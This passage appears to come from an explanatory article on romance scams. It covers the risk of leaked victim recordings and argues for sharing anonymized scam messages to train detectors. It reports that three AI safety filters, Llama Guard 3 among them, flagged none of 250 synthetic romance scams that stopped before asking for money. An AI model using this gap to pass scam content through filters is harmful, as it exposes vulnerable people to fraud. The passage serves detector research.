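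Leaked recordings of real victims could also help scammers target those people again. Workers in the scam compounds use the first few conversations to find out a person's name, age, job, family background and investment experience, then decide whether to continue. A recording could give them much of this information and show that the person had once believed a scammer. This makes it important to remove personal details before sharing recordings, as South Korea's forensic service does.

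Keeping all the data secret would also make detectors harder to build, because they need examples of friendly scam messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three safety filters on 250 synthetic romance scams that stopped before any request for money. The filters correctly identified none of them, although one, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of synthetic tax scams. Companies could share the scammers' messages without personal details or the AI victims' replies. This would give detector developers the examples they lack while teaching large scam operations little they don't already know.
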